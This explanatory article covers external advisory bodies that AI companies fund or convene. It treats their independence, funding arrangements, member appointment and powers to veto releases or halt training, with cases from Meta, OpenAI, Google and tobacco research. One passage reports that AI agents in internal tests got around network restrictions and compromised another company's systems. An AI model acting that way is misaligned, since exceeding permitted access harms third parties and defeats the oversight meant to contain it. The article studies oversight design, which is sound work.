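# External advisory bodies funded or convened by AI companies: independence, conflicts of interest and the power to halt research

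## What an external advisory body is and what powers it can hold

An external advisory body is a group of people who do not work for an artificial intelligence company but whom the company has brought together or approached to judge its work. Some are permanent and others exist for a single task. They have reviewed ethics principles, social media posts and, in autumn 2026, how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, should publish mathematical results produced by one of its models. The developer is the company or laboratory whose research or products the body examines.

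If an external advisory body tells a developer to stop, the developer usually hears it out and then makes its own decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that at most laboratories an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in that conclusion. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports it. That paper scored the safety policies that developers publish and found that most contain no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. Such scores measure documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its written policy.

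### Neighbouring arrangements

An advisory body is different from a committee of the company's own directors, which can give orders because directors govern the company and can replace its executives. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of this kind. It sits within the nonprofit that controls the business and can halt a model's release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A trust that appoints directors influences the company indirectly. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of that company's seven directors. Who has the final say on releasing a particular Anthropic model is less certain, and Stokel-Walker finds no clear answer in the prospectus for the company's share offering.

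A hired auditor or evaluator tests something specific under a contract and reports the result. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. An evaluator establishes whether a safeguard works, while an adviser gives an opinion on what the company should do about it and may have run no tests. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the voluntary agreement that executives of six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors, and it does not include a panel of outside advisers.

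An advisory body has only the powers that the developer gave it, unlike a government regulator, whose power comes from statute and can bind a company that never agreed to it. Those powers are normally set out in a charter, the written document that also sets the body's remit, membership and funding. Many bodies also have a host, such as a research institute, which houses them and provides staff, legal help or a bank account.

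### Independence and authority

An advisory body is independent if it can reach and state a judgment the developer dislikes without being shut down or losing money, members or access to information. Its authority depends on what the developer must do once it has reached a judgment. A body can have one without the other, as some invented cases show.

An advisory body can be independent of a developer without having authority over it, or have authority without being independent. Consultants have neither if the developer pays them a retainer, decides each year whether to renew it, and doesn't read their memos. A panel that a learned society chooses and pays from its own endowment is independent, but it has no authority if the developer ships its products on schedule despite the panel's blunt public reports. A panel that must sign off on every model release has authority on paper, but it is unlikely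 to withhold its signature if the chief executive picks its members and can dismiss any of them at will. A body would have both independence and authority if its members served a single six-year term, drew on money that the developer had irrevocably handed over, and held a contract under which no training run above a stated size could start without their consent.

Writers on the subject often treat independence and the power to make binding decisions as one thing. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, count that power as part of independence. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, and for a body like theirs the two do go together. But defining independence this way may lead readers to assume that any "independent" panel can stop a company from doing something. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a narrower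 test from NASA, where the team that checks safety-critical software has its own technical staff, managers and budget, none of which gives it power over a launch.

### The scale of authority

The possible powers run from almost nothing to a great deal.

1. The developer consults the members in private and owes them no more than a hearing. IMD, a business school, describes the typical corporate ethics board in these terms, as a "sounding board" of experts whom the business itself appoints.
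2. The members publish their advice. The developer may still ignore it, so this too is only advisory power, but outsiders can now compare the advice with what the developer did. AGMAI, the mathematics group that advised OpenAI, publishes its recommendations and disclaims any decision-making power.
3. The developer must answer. Under a comply-or-explain duty it can refuse a recommendation but has to give its reasons, usually in public.
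4. The body can delay a decision, for a fixed period or until the developer supplies some missing evidence. The developer still wins in the end, though directors, employees and journalists have had time to react.
5. The body settles one defined kind of question. This is a delegated decision, and the standard case is the Oversight Board, whose orders to remove or restore a post bind Meta.
6. The body can block a release. A power to prevent a step that the developer wants to take is a veto.
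7. The body can halt research or training already under way, which is halting authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

A higher step does not always mean more influence. A body that makes final rulings on individual posts may have no say over how its developer trains models, while a respected panel that can publish its views could have more influence on training. Influence also depends on the legal basis of a body's powers. If a developer breaks a contract, a court will often award compensation and let the developer's decision stand, whereas rights attached to shares or written into the company's constitution are harder to override by paying compensation.

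How much a veto achieves is itself in dispute. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on the military use of AI research, makes the case for it in symbols. Its first premise is that ethical knowledge about a technology, without the authority to refuse its use, leads to military or other abuse. Its second is that no abuse follows where people have the knowledge, hold a protected veto and have identified a credible risk. From these the paper concludes that abuse is far less likely with a veto than without. The complaint behind this is a fair one, since ethics statements that nobody can enforce have little to push with. The inference is too quick. Write $M$ for abuse, $V$ for the veto, $K$ for the knowledge and $R$ for the identification of a credible risk. The second premise then yields only

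$$P(M \mid V) \le 1 - P(K \land R \mid V),$$

so a body that has the knowledge but spots a credible risk in three cases out of ten could still preside over abuse in the other seven. What members can see therefore limits what their veto is worth.

The second premise also assumes that whoever holds a veto will use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a counterexample from banking. The Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, and it voiced concern for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. They therefore treat an untried power to stop as "a claim, not a fact". They ask each laboratory to name the person who holds the power, give the date it took effect and publish figures on its use. They also ask each laboratory to show that someone has exercised or tested the stop under independent observation,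 or to admit that nobody has.

### Why stopping research differs from stopping a release

A release is a public event with a date, which customers notice and at which most legal duties begin. Research happens earlier, inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term internal deployment for a company's in-house use of its own AI systems, for instance to automate further research, and concludes that governance of this use "appears absent". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reaches a similar view from a legal perspective. Customers and journalists can complain about a released product, and companies often respond. Internal use draws no such complaints, although choices made during it shape later products.

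A lot can happen in AI research before there is a product to block. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the company began training a mathematics model on 28 August 2026, and that by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. A panel with a veto over product releases would have had nothing to decide in those 24 days. OpenAI then sought outside advice on how to release the results, after the research had been done.

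Research can also cause harm before a product is released. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, between May and July 2026 AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's engineers, who had full access, noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. An external advisory body that meets a few times a year would presumably have taken longer, unless someone inside the company had told it.

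A body that is meant to halt research therefore needs to know about decisions made long before a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. They propose a short published list of steps that an outside supervisor could stop: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The training run comes before any release, and a company could let agents operate outside the test environment without releasing them.

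Developers also have more reason to resist a halt to training than a delay to a release. A product delayed by a month can still go on sale, but a developer that stops a training run loses time while its competitors continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that stops on training should take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed up. They also acknowledge that a right to order a stop is useless if nobody can technically carry it out.

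Outsiders are starting to see some of this earlier work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that the first assessments under its November agreements cover models "during training and internal use". He welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Why developers create these bodies and why outsiders join

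The most innocent reason for a company to convene an external advisory body is to get expertise it lacks. A company that builds language models may employ few people who know how mathematicians assign credit or how a hiring tool goes wrong in practice. Its directors, many of them part-time, depend on what management chooses to tell them, so a second source of information is useful to them.

Developers also use outside advisers to gain credibility, and are fairly open about it. *SCOR* (2025), a framework for managing AI inside companies, recommends outside advisers partly because they reassure regulators and the public that a company is not "marking its own homework". But its example panel also includes the company's own engineers, risk officers and lawyers, so the company would still be assessing much of its own work. OpenAI described its mathematics group as a "bridge" to mathematicians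 and the public, according to WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026). The announcement followed an open letter in which mathematicians objected to using open problems as a benchmark for AI. The group could be a response to criticism or a way of managing it, depending on what OpenAI does with advice it dislikes.

Yoshino and Lemos argue that laws are necessary but slow, and that a standing body can respond to a new generation of technology while legislators are still dealing with the previous one. A sceptic would answer that a visible panel makes a law look less urgent. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the large laboratories were planning their own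 standards body, modelled on the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. They had first asked for federal oversight. The laboratories may have wanted to head off legislation, or they may have waited for legislation that did not come, and this history is equally consistent with both.

A developer's concessions to an advisory panel are easier to observe than its motives for convening one. A developer that wants only expertise can consult experts privately. If it also wants to be believed, it has to give something up, such as control over who sits on the panel or the option to leave the panel's recommendations unanswered. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, applied a similar standard to a proposed government review of new models and argued that review "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. That standard is too strict for a panel that only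 explains how mathematicians publish, but it seems about right for one that a company presents as a safeguard.

Outsiders have an understandable reason to join an advisory body, since the developer will act in any case and may act better with advice. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that the group aims to represent mathematicians' interests as well as it can. He says that he and the other eight members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. He has an interest in the group's reputation, but his claims are specific enough that a leaked contract could refute them.

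On a sceptical reading, members lend their reputations to decisions they do not control, and money is only one of the things a company can offer them. Hatheway points out that academic researchers rely on partnerships with companies for computing power, and that this affects which questions they ask. Scientists also value an early look at important results. Such a secondary interest, whether in money, career or access, is a conflict of interest if it could bias the judgment of a member or a host. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the member withdraws from the decision. Recusal works when a member holds shares in one company, but it is much less effective when nearly every qualified person depends on the same few developers.

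### The design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the fullest account of how to build such a body. It defines an ethics board broadly, as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so its five-part scheme covers committees of employees as well as outsiders.

| Design choice | Main options | What turns on it |
|---|---|---|
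| Responsibilities | Advise directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, review risk management, interpret ethics principles, receive whistleblowers | Whether the body hears of a problem while someone can still act on it |
| Legal structure | Separate legal entity under contract, or a unit inside the company | An outside entity is harder to control, an inside one learns more |
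| Membership | Who appoints and removes members, how many there are, what they know, how much time and pay they get | Whether members can afford to disagree |
| Decision-making | Voting rules, and whether decisions bind the company | Authority |
| Resources | Money, information, outside experts | Whether the body can check what the company tells it |

Schuett and colleagues recommend no single design for an ethics board, and they note that such a board usually cannot force the directors to do anything. They also warn that other teams may examine dangers less carefully if they start to rely on the board. If the board is part-time and can manage only a quick check, the company would then be worse protected than before.

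Later writers are more prescriptive. Yoshino and Lemos set out a minimum: funding that the company cannot withdraw, fixed and staggered terms with removal only for cause, members from around the world, published reasons, a defined remit, and a public reply from the company to both binding decisions and recommendations. Most of these requirements protect the body's independence. The binding decisions and the company's replies concern its authority, but the list does not specify which decisions should be binding.

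Rosenbacke and colleagues depart further from the 2023 scheme on timing, proposing that an outsider be able to stop a training run before it starts. Schuett and colleagues call deployment the "decisive moment" and suggest that a board might veto or at least delay it, but on research priorities they give the board only a chance to persuade. That emphasis was reasonable when most of the visible harm came from released products, but it looks too narrow after the events of summer 2026. The power to stop training runs is the most substantial change proposed to the scheme since 2023, though it has not yet been put into practice.

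## Who founds, pays for and hosts the body

The party that founds an external advisory body usually writes its charter, and so decides which questions it will consider. One company can found the body, fund its work and employ its staff, or several parties can divide these roles. OpenAI first approached a few mathematicians about an external advisory board. According to AGMAI, they agreed with the company to form their own group instead, and invited the remaining members themselves. OpenAI prompted the group's creation and gave it its first task, but it neither pays nor hosts the members.

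Funding affects judgment mainly through the prospect of losing it, since members and staff usually know who could cut the money and when. The six arrangements below differ on both points.

| Arrangement | Who can cut the money | How fast | Effect on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment by the developer | The developer alone | At the next renewal | Strong pressure, with a known date |
| Irrevocable trust | Nobody, for money already paid in; the developer, for anything further | When the reserve runs out | Little pressure at first, more as the reserve shrinks |
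| Pool of several companies | Each company for its own share | Usually within a budget year | Protects against one offended company, not against an interest they all share |
| Matched public money | The companies or the government, each for its own part | Usually within a budget year | Each payer checks the other, if they want different answers |
| University or institute host | The host, or the donors behind it | When a grant or agreement ends | Indirect, through the host's other dealings with the developer |
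| Unpaid service | Nobody, since there is no pay | Not applicable, though members can leave at once | No pay to lose, but little time or staff to check anything |

A developer that funds the body year by year can end the arrangement by not renewing it, without giving a reason, and outsiders may not notice for months. Members who want the work to continue, and employees whose salaries depend on it, will have the renewal date in mind when they draft a report critical of the developer. A notice period is a simple remedy. If the developer must keep paying for two years after it announces its withdrawal, the body can finish its current work and publish it. Most of the other arrangements are meant to make the body's judgments more independent of its funder than this.

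### The trust behind Meta's Oversight Board

Meta pays for its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust. The founding deed, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), took effect on 16 October 2019, before the company was renamed Meta. It set up a purpose trust under Delaware law, which serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. The company cannot reclaim what it has paid in, and no one has to pay in more, apart from one small exception for insurance. Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) also announced a separate legal entity to employ the Board's staff and contract with its members, so that none of them would work for Facebook.

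Both terms remain in the trust agreement as amended in December 2025, which the Oversight Board (2025) has put online. A bank or trust company holds the money, and three to six individual trustees decide when to release it to the entity that runs the Board. The Board's co-chairs are now managers of that entity alongside the trustees, but only the trustees can order payments from the trust.

Meta appoints those trustees and names their chair, although it cannot choose a sitting Board member. A trustee serves two years at first and three years in each later term. Meta can direct a trustee to resign without cause in the last six months of any term, and also in the opening months of a renewed one. The amended text gives both six and twelve months for that opening window, so Meta can remove a trustee during either a third or a half of each renewed term, depending on which figure applies. This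 gives Meta influence over the people who set the budget, but no direct influence over decisions about posts, which trustees do not make. Trustees earn $200,000 a year each, and the chair earns $220,000, before adjustment for inflation.

Meta has no duty to renew the trust's funding. The trustees may send it a financial report and recommend a further contribution, which Meta can refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion". The exception is the managers' insurance premiums, which Meta must pay if the trust cannot. If the trustees conclude that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, what is left goes to organisations that protect free expression, chosen by the trustees and Meta.

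Meta's contributions have become much smaller. It announced $130 million in 2019 and a further $150 million in 2022, according to the Oversight Board's statement. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) describes the second sum as a three-year commitment made in July of that year. Sources differ on the next payment. The chair of the trust, in the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), describes a single contribution of $30 million in 2024 that pays for operations through 2027. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* reports that Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. The chair's version deserves more weight because he helps control the money, but it comes from a foreword, not from financial statements. Meta receives audited accounts every year, and the bank may publish them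 only after Meta approves them.

CNA also puts the latest top-up, in May 2026, at $13 million. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Board co-chair Carozza writes that it secures the Board's work through 2028. He says Meta "has committed" the money and that it "will go into" the trust. This wording matters because only money that has reached the trust is irrevocable.

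If Meta stopped paying at the end of 2026, the Board could run for two more years, provided that the $13 million had already reached the trust. Without it, the Board would have one year. Both answers assume that the Board spends at its newly reduced rate. On the chair's figures, Meta's first three contributions came to $310 million and had to last from October 2019 to the end of 2027, a little over eight years:

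$$\frac{130 + 150 + 30}{8.2} \approx 38 \text{ million dollars a year.}$$

The latest $13 million is meant to fund the Board for one year. If 2027 costs the same and the trust is empty at the end of 2028, the trust would hold $26 million at the end of 2026, enough for about eight months at the Board's old average rate of spending. The reserve is larger if savings from earlier years are covering part of 2028, which they may be, but the Board seems to have gained its second year mostly by shrinking.

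Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* supports that reading. Citing unnamed sources, it reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might end it after that. It also reported that staff expected another round of layoffs. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) dates the report to 2 April, eight weeks before the top-up. The top-up announced in May runs out just when Meta had discussed ending its funding, so it does not contradict the April report.

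It is harder to tell whether the money has affected the Board's decisions. In May 2022 the Board called it "disappointing" that Meta had withdrawn a request for guidance on the war in Ukraine, and two months later Meta committed $150 million. In April 2025 the Board sharply criticised Meta for dismantling its American fact-checking, and cuts followed in 2026. The cuts look like punishment, but Platformer's sources also say Meta was saving money to build AI infrastructure, and Tech Brew reports that the cuts came in a year when Meta was dismantling much of its content moderation. The Board did at least publish its criticism knowing that Meta had yet to make its next funding decision.

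The Board could also look for other customers. Platformer mentions a possible break in which the trust would create a new entity to do similar work for other platforms. The 2019 deed covered only Facebook's own services, while the current one covers "one or more online platforms", so the trust's purpose would allow this work. But the deed requires Meta's consent to form a company.

Irrevocable funding, which Yoshino and Lemos recommend to AI companies, prevents a developer from suddenly withdrawing money it has already committed, but doesn't oblige it to provide more. The body would still have to ask for more money unless its endowment were large enough for investment income to cover its budget. With a budget of $38 million a year and a 4 percent return, that would take $950 million, about three times what Meta had contributed by the end of 2024.

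### The tobacco industry's research council

Several companies can pay into a shared fund so that no single company can end the work by withdrawing its money. The large AI laboratories would have such a fund if they jointly financed the standards body they were planning in September 2026. A shared fund offers less protection when all the companies fear the same finding, as American cigarette makers did in the 1950s.

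In 1954, as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a powerful public relations firm, established the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. It later became the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and the strategy was to fund research that kept a controversy alive. The committee could draw on the sugar industry's experience, since *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that in 1954 it hired Robert Hockett, the first scientific director of that industry's research foundation, as its associate scientific director.

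The council's scientific advisory board consisted of established researchers, who judged grant applications much as a public funding agency would. Its first chairman was the geneticist Clarence Cook Little. Many of the grants went to basic research on how cancers and heart disease develop. Some of that work was good, and most of the scientists who did it were not apologists for cigarettes. Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed researchers with council grants, and the large majority said that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases.

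Each grant let the tobacco companies tell the public that scientists were still investigating whether cigarettes caused disease, whatever the individual scientist believed. The advisory board chose among proposals on the biology of disease, and nobody had asked it whether the evidence against cigarettes was already good enough to act on. Its members could judge every application honestly and still help their funders, because the companies benefited from the programme's existence.

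Tobacco industry lawyers selected "special projects", which had more direct legal value, outside the advisory board's ordinary review. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Bero, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) reconstructs the process from leaked papers of the tobacco company Brown and Williamson. It shows that lawyers weighed how useful a project would be in court and in public argument, and that some funding recipients could later serve as witnesses. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of the cigarette maker Philip Morris in Thailand, treats the lawyers' part in shaping tobacco science as well established by academic research and litigation.

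Outsiders saw the same council's name on the respectable programme and the lawyers' programme, so the advisory board's integrity lent credibility to projects it had not reviewed. An AI developer could produce the same effect even if its panel acted in good faith. It might ask respected outsiders how to announce a model's results, take all their advice, and leave its own staff to decide whether to train the next model. The panel's honesty would give the public no information about the staff's decision. A reader can detect this only by comparing the panel's remit with a list of the decisions the developer makes elsewhere, which only the developer can supply.

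Tobacco companies pooled their money to give the council stable, ample funding for more than four decades, until they agreed to close it in 1998 as part of their settlement with American states. The stability did little for the council's independence, because none of the companies wanted a clear answer.

### The Health Effects Institute

American vehicle makers faced a similar problem in the late 1970s, when they needed research on exhaust fumes but nobody would have trusted studies that they alone had paid for. The manufacturers suspected the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets US air pollution limits, of shaping its science to justify its rules. In 1980 the EPA and the manufacturers set up the Health Effects Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, and each side agreed to pay about half of its core budget. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor whom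 President Nixon had ordered fired.

The institute divides its work so that no one group controls a study from start to finish. A board of directors without ties to the sponsors governs the institute. A research committee chooses and supervises the studies. A separate review committee, which has no part in choosing studies, assesses each finished report and writes a commentary that the institute publishes with the findings. Sponsors can suggest topics but cannot withhold results. The institute does not recommend policy, which keeps both funders involved but limits what it can contribute when the science is settled and the dispute is over what to do.

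The Health Effects Institute's best-known test concerned a study it had not commissioned. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities*, published in 1993 by Dockery, Pope and colleagues from research led at Harvard, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, it found a death rate 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this work for its 1997 limit on fine particles, and industry groups demanded the underlying data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis instead of handing the records to its critics.

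The institute brought in a team that had taken no part in the original research, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team checked the data against the original records, then repeated the published calculation and got 28 percent, compared with the Harvard group's 26 percent. It then tested whether the association held under other statistical models and with variables that the first analysis had left out. It did, although it was stronger among people with less education. Krewski, Burnett and colleagues published the findings in 2000, and a panel of the institute reviewed them separately.

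This is good evidence that a body half funded by industry can confirm a finding that industry dislikes. But the EPA paid the other half and had already based a rule on the Harvard result, so only one of the two funders had reason to be disappointed. The new limit also affected more than vehicle makers, because power stations and factories emit fine particles too. A conclusion that neither funder wanted would be a harder test of independence.

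Matched funding can also fail on the public side, because the EPA's contribution depends on yearly appropriations by Congress and on an administration willing to spend them. A government hostile to air pollution research could remove about half the core budget within a year without changing the institute's charter. The companies could withdraw their half just as easily. The institute is protected by each side's need for a referee the other will accept, but that need weakens if a government stops regulating.

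Companies can influence which questions get studied even when public money pays for the research. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, ran a smoking research programme whose main goal was a safer cigarette. The agency invited tobacco companies onto the planning committee because it wanted their knowledge of the product, assumed they were interested in making safer cigarettes, and expected to need their cooperation later. A government planning AI safety research would have the same reasons to involve AI developers. The Health Effects Institute partly avoids this problem by keeping sponsors' employees off the committees that choose and judge its studies.

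### Hosts and volunteers

If a journalist or a shareholder threatens to sue a body, its host's willingness to defend the members may matter more than the fees they receive. The host can also withdraw its help, but in most cases it would have to tell the members and perhaps wait for an agreement to expire, so withdrawing would take longer than it takes a developer to decline to renew.

Universities are the obvious hosts because they have tenured staff and a reputation for free inquiry. But many also want research grants and computing power from the same developers. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. That institute does research and is not an advisory panel, but a university that hosted a panel while receiving this kind of funding would have a conflict of interest. Even if the panel's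 members owed the company nothing, the university's administrators might be preparing their next grant application to it. Separate accounts help only with misuse of the grant itself. A more useful safeguard would be for the host to publish everything it receives from the developer, including computing credits, and to promise in writing not to end the hosting agreement because of the panel's advice.

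The Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in Princeton, hosts the mathematics group, whose members are unpaid. Hairer writes that the institute has so far helped mainly with computing, legal matters and communications, and that only the nine members take part in their conversations. OpenAI therefore pays the members no fee that it could withhold, and none of its staff take part in the discussions.

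Unpaid members need another source of income, usually a university salary, so an unpaid panel tends to draw on people whose employers tolerate the time it takes. That may suit a few weeks of advice on publishing theorems. It would suit a standing review of training runs much less well, because the reviewers must be able to read logs and chase missing documents over many months. An unpaid body can be free to say what it likes but unable to check whether the developer's account is true. The developer can also stop answering the body's emails, which costs no money and does not count as a budget cut.

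### What studies of research funding have measured

Advisory panels are too few and too varied for anyone to have measured how their funding affects their advice. Researchers have studied the effect of funding in published science, where there are many more cases to examine.

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. They recorded what each concluded, assessed its quality and checked whether its authors had links to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews with such links, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. From those counts the crude odds ratio is

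$$\frac{29/2}{10/65} \approx 94.$$

After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, the odds ratio was 88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16 to 476. The interval is so wide because only two industry-linked reviews disagreed with the rest of that group. The plain percentages, 94 against 13, differ about sevenfold, which is less than an odds ratio of 88 may suggest but still a very large gap. Differences in the quality of the articles did not explain it.

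The tobacco industry is an extreme case. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the health research organisation Cochrane, covered medicine more broadly. It combined papers that had compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported favourable results for a treatment, about 64 percent of the manufacturer-funded ones would.

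The sponsored studies were no worse on most of the usual checks for bias, and they did somewhat better on blinding (concealing who receives which treatment). The difference in results probably comes from choices those checks miss, such as which rival drug the company tests against, at what dose, and which findings it publishes. A manufacturer can run an honest trial of a question it expects to be answered in its favor. Something close to this happened at the tobacco council, where the reviewing was often sound but the choice of research topics favored the industry.

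*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to more than 11 percent in 2020, and these papers increasingly cited one another. Their higher citation impact may be partly due to the better equipment available to well-funded groups. The study did not test whether company money made papers' conclusions more favorable to companies.

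*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) comes closer to answering that question, though only for social media. It found that about half of the social media papers in top journals had authors with industry ties that journals would normally expect them to disclose, and that most of those ties went undisclosed. Papers with ties were also less likely to study the effects of platform-wide features. Checking each paper for errors would not reveal this difference in subject matter.

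These findings cannot be applied directly to advisory panels. The studies are observational, so they cannot show whether funders change people's minds or pick people who already agree with them. The distinction hardly matters to a reader of passive-smoking reviews, but it matters a great deal to someone designing a panel, because an irrevocable trust protects members from later pressure but does not prevent a developer from appointing sympathetic members in the first place. Trials and reviews also end in a conclusion that researchers can code as favourable or unfavourable, whereas a panel's advice is often mixed and may be partly confidential. The panel's most important effect could be a plan that the developer quietly dropped. To estimate the effect of money on advice, researchers would need several panels with different funding to answer the same question from the same documents, and no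 developer has arranged that.

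## How members are chosen and what conflicts of interest they bring

A developer can fill an external advisory body with people who already agree with it, no matter how it pays for the body. Whether it does depends on who appoints the members and, even more, on who can dismiss them.

Developers usually appoint the members themselves. Google named all eight members of an advisory council it set up in 2019, according to Exeter College's *Professor Floridi appointed to Google’s Advanced Technology External Advisory Council* (2019). This approach is quick, and the developer knows what expertise it lacks. But the developer can also read what candidates have published and choose a panel likely to agree with it, without asking anyone to compromise their views.

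If sitting members choose new members, the developer no longer can, although someone still has to choose the first ones. The mathematicians whom OpenAI first approached chose the rest of their group. But people tend to invite colleagues they know and trust, so after a few rounds the body may represent a single circle of friends.

Seeking nominations from outside, through a learned society or a public call for names, partly avoids both problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has about 30 advisory committees and usually asks the public for nominations, although the health secretary and the agency's head can also appoint members directly. The National Academies, a private institution that advises the US government on science, publishes a provisional list of each committee's members and takes public comments, normally for 20 days, before confirming the appointments.

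Committee members chosen to represent outsiders may still have ties to the companies whose work they review. The FDA's drug committees include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings held between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At about 11 percent, the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review. An AI developer that asked a digital rights group to nominate a member would need to check whether it had donated to that group.

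### Terms, renewal and removal

The power to remove members matters more than the power to appoint them because the developer can use it after seeing how they behave. When the developer appoints someone, it has to guess from past work how that person will judge questions that haven't come up yet. When it considers dismissing a member, it knows how she has voted, and the other members are aware of this. If the developer can dismiss members at will, they risk their seats whenever they issue a critical report. A secure term lets them change their minds about the developer in response to evidence without that risk.

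Short renewable terms have much the same effect, because a developer can remove a member without giving a reason by declining to renew her term. The usual remedy is to give each member a single long term and stagger the end dates. For example, if a panel's nine members each serve one six-year term and three seats fall vacant every two years, a new chief executive who wanted a different majority would need two rounds of appointments. The second round would come between two and four years after he took office.

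How well a for-cause removal rule protects members depends on how the charter defines cause and who applies the definition. Members of FDA advisory committees serve terms of up to four years, and the agency can remove them for good cause. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists demonstrated bias that interferes with objective advice as one example of good cause. An AI developer could stretch a clause like that to cover a member who kept voting against the company. The charter of Meta's Oversight Board is tighter, because it lets the trustees remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for the member's decisions about posts.

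In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, and named replacements within days. He gave conflicts of interest as a reason. Researchers reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that August that the share of members declaring a conflict had fallen from about 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Tighter rules on conflicts over that period did not protect the members, because one official could dismiss them all.

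### Google's advisory council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and ended it nine days later, before it had met. The company wanted advice on questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council's eight members included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi and, according to Packt Hub, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah and the language technology researcher De Kai. The Japan Times (2019) also named the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former US deputy secretary of state William J. Burns and Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. The eighth member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

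On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal over what they described as her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views (Fortune, 2019). *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) reports that almost a thousand people, including academics and people from other companies, had by then signed a letter against the council's make-up. On 4 April Google added a note to its original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was ending it.

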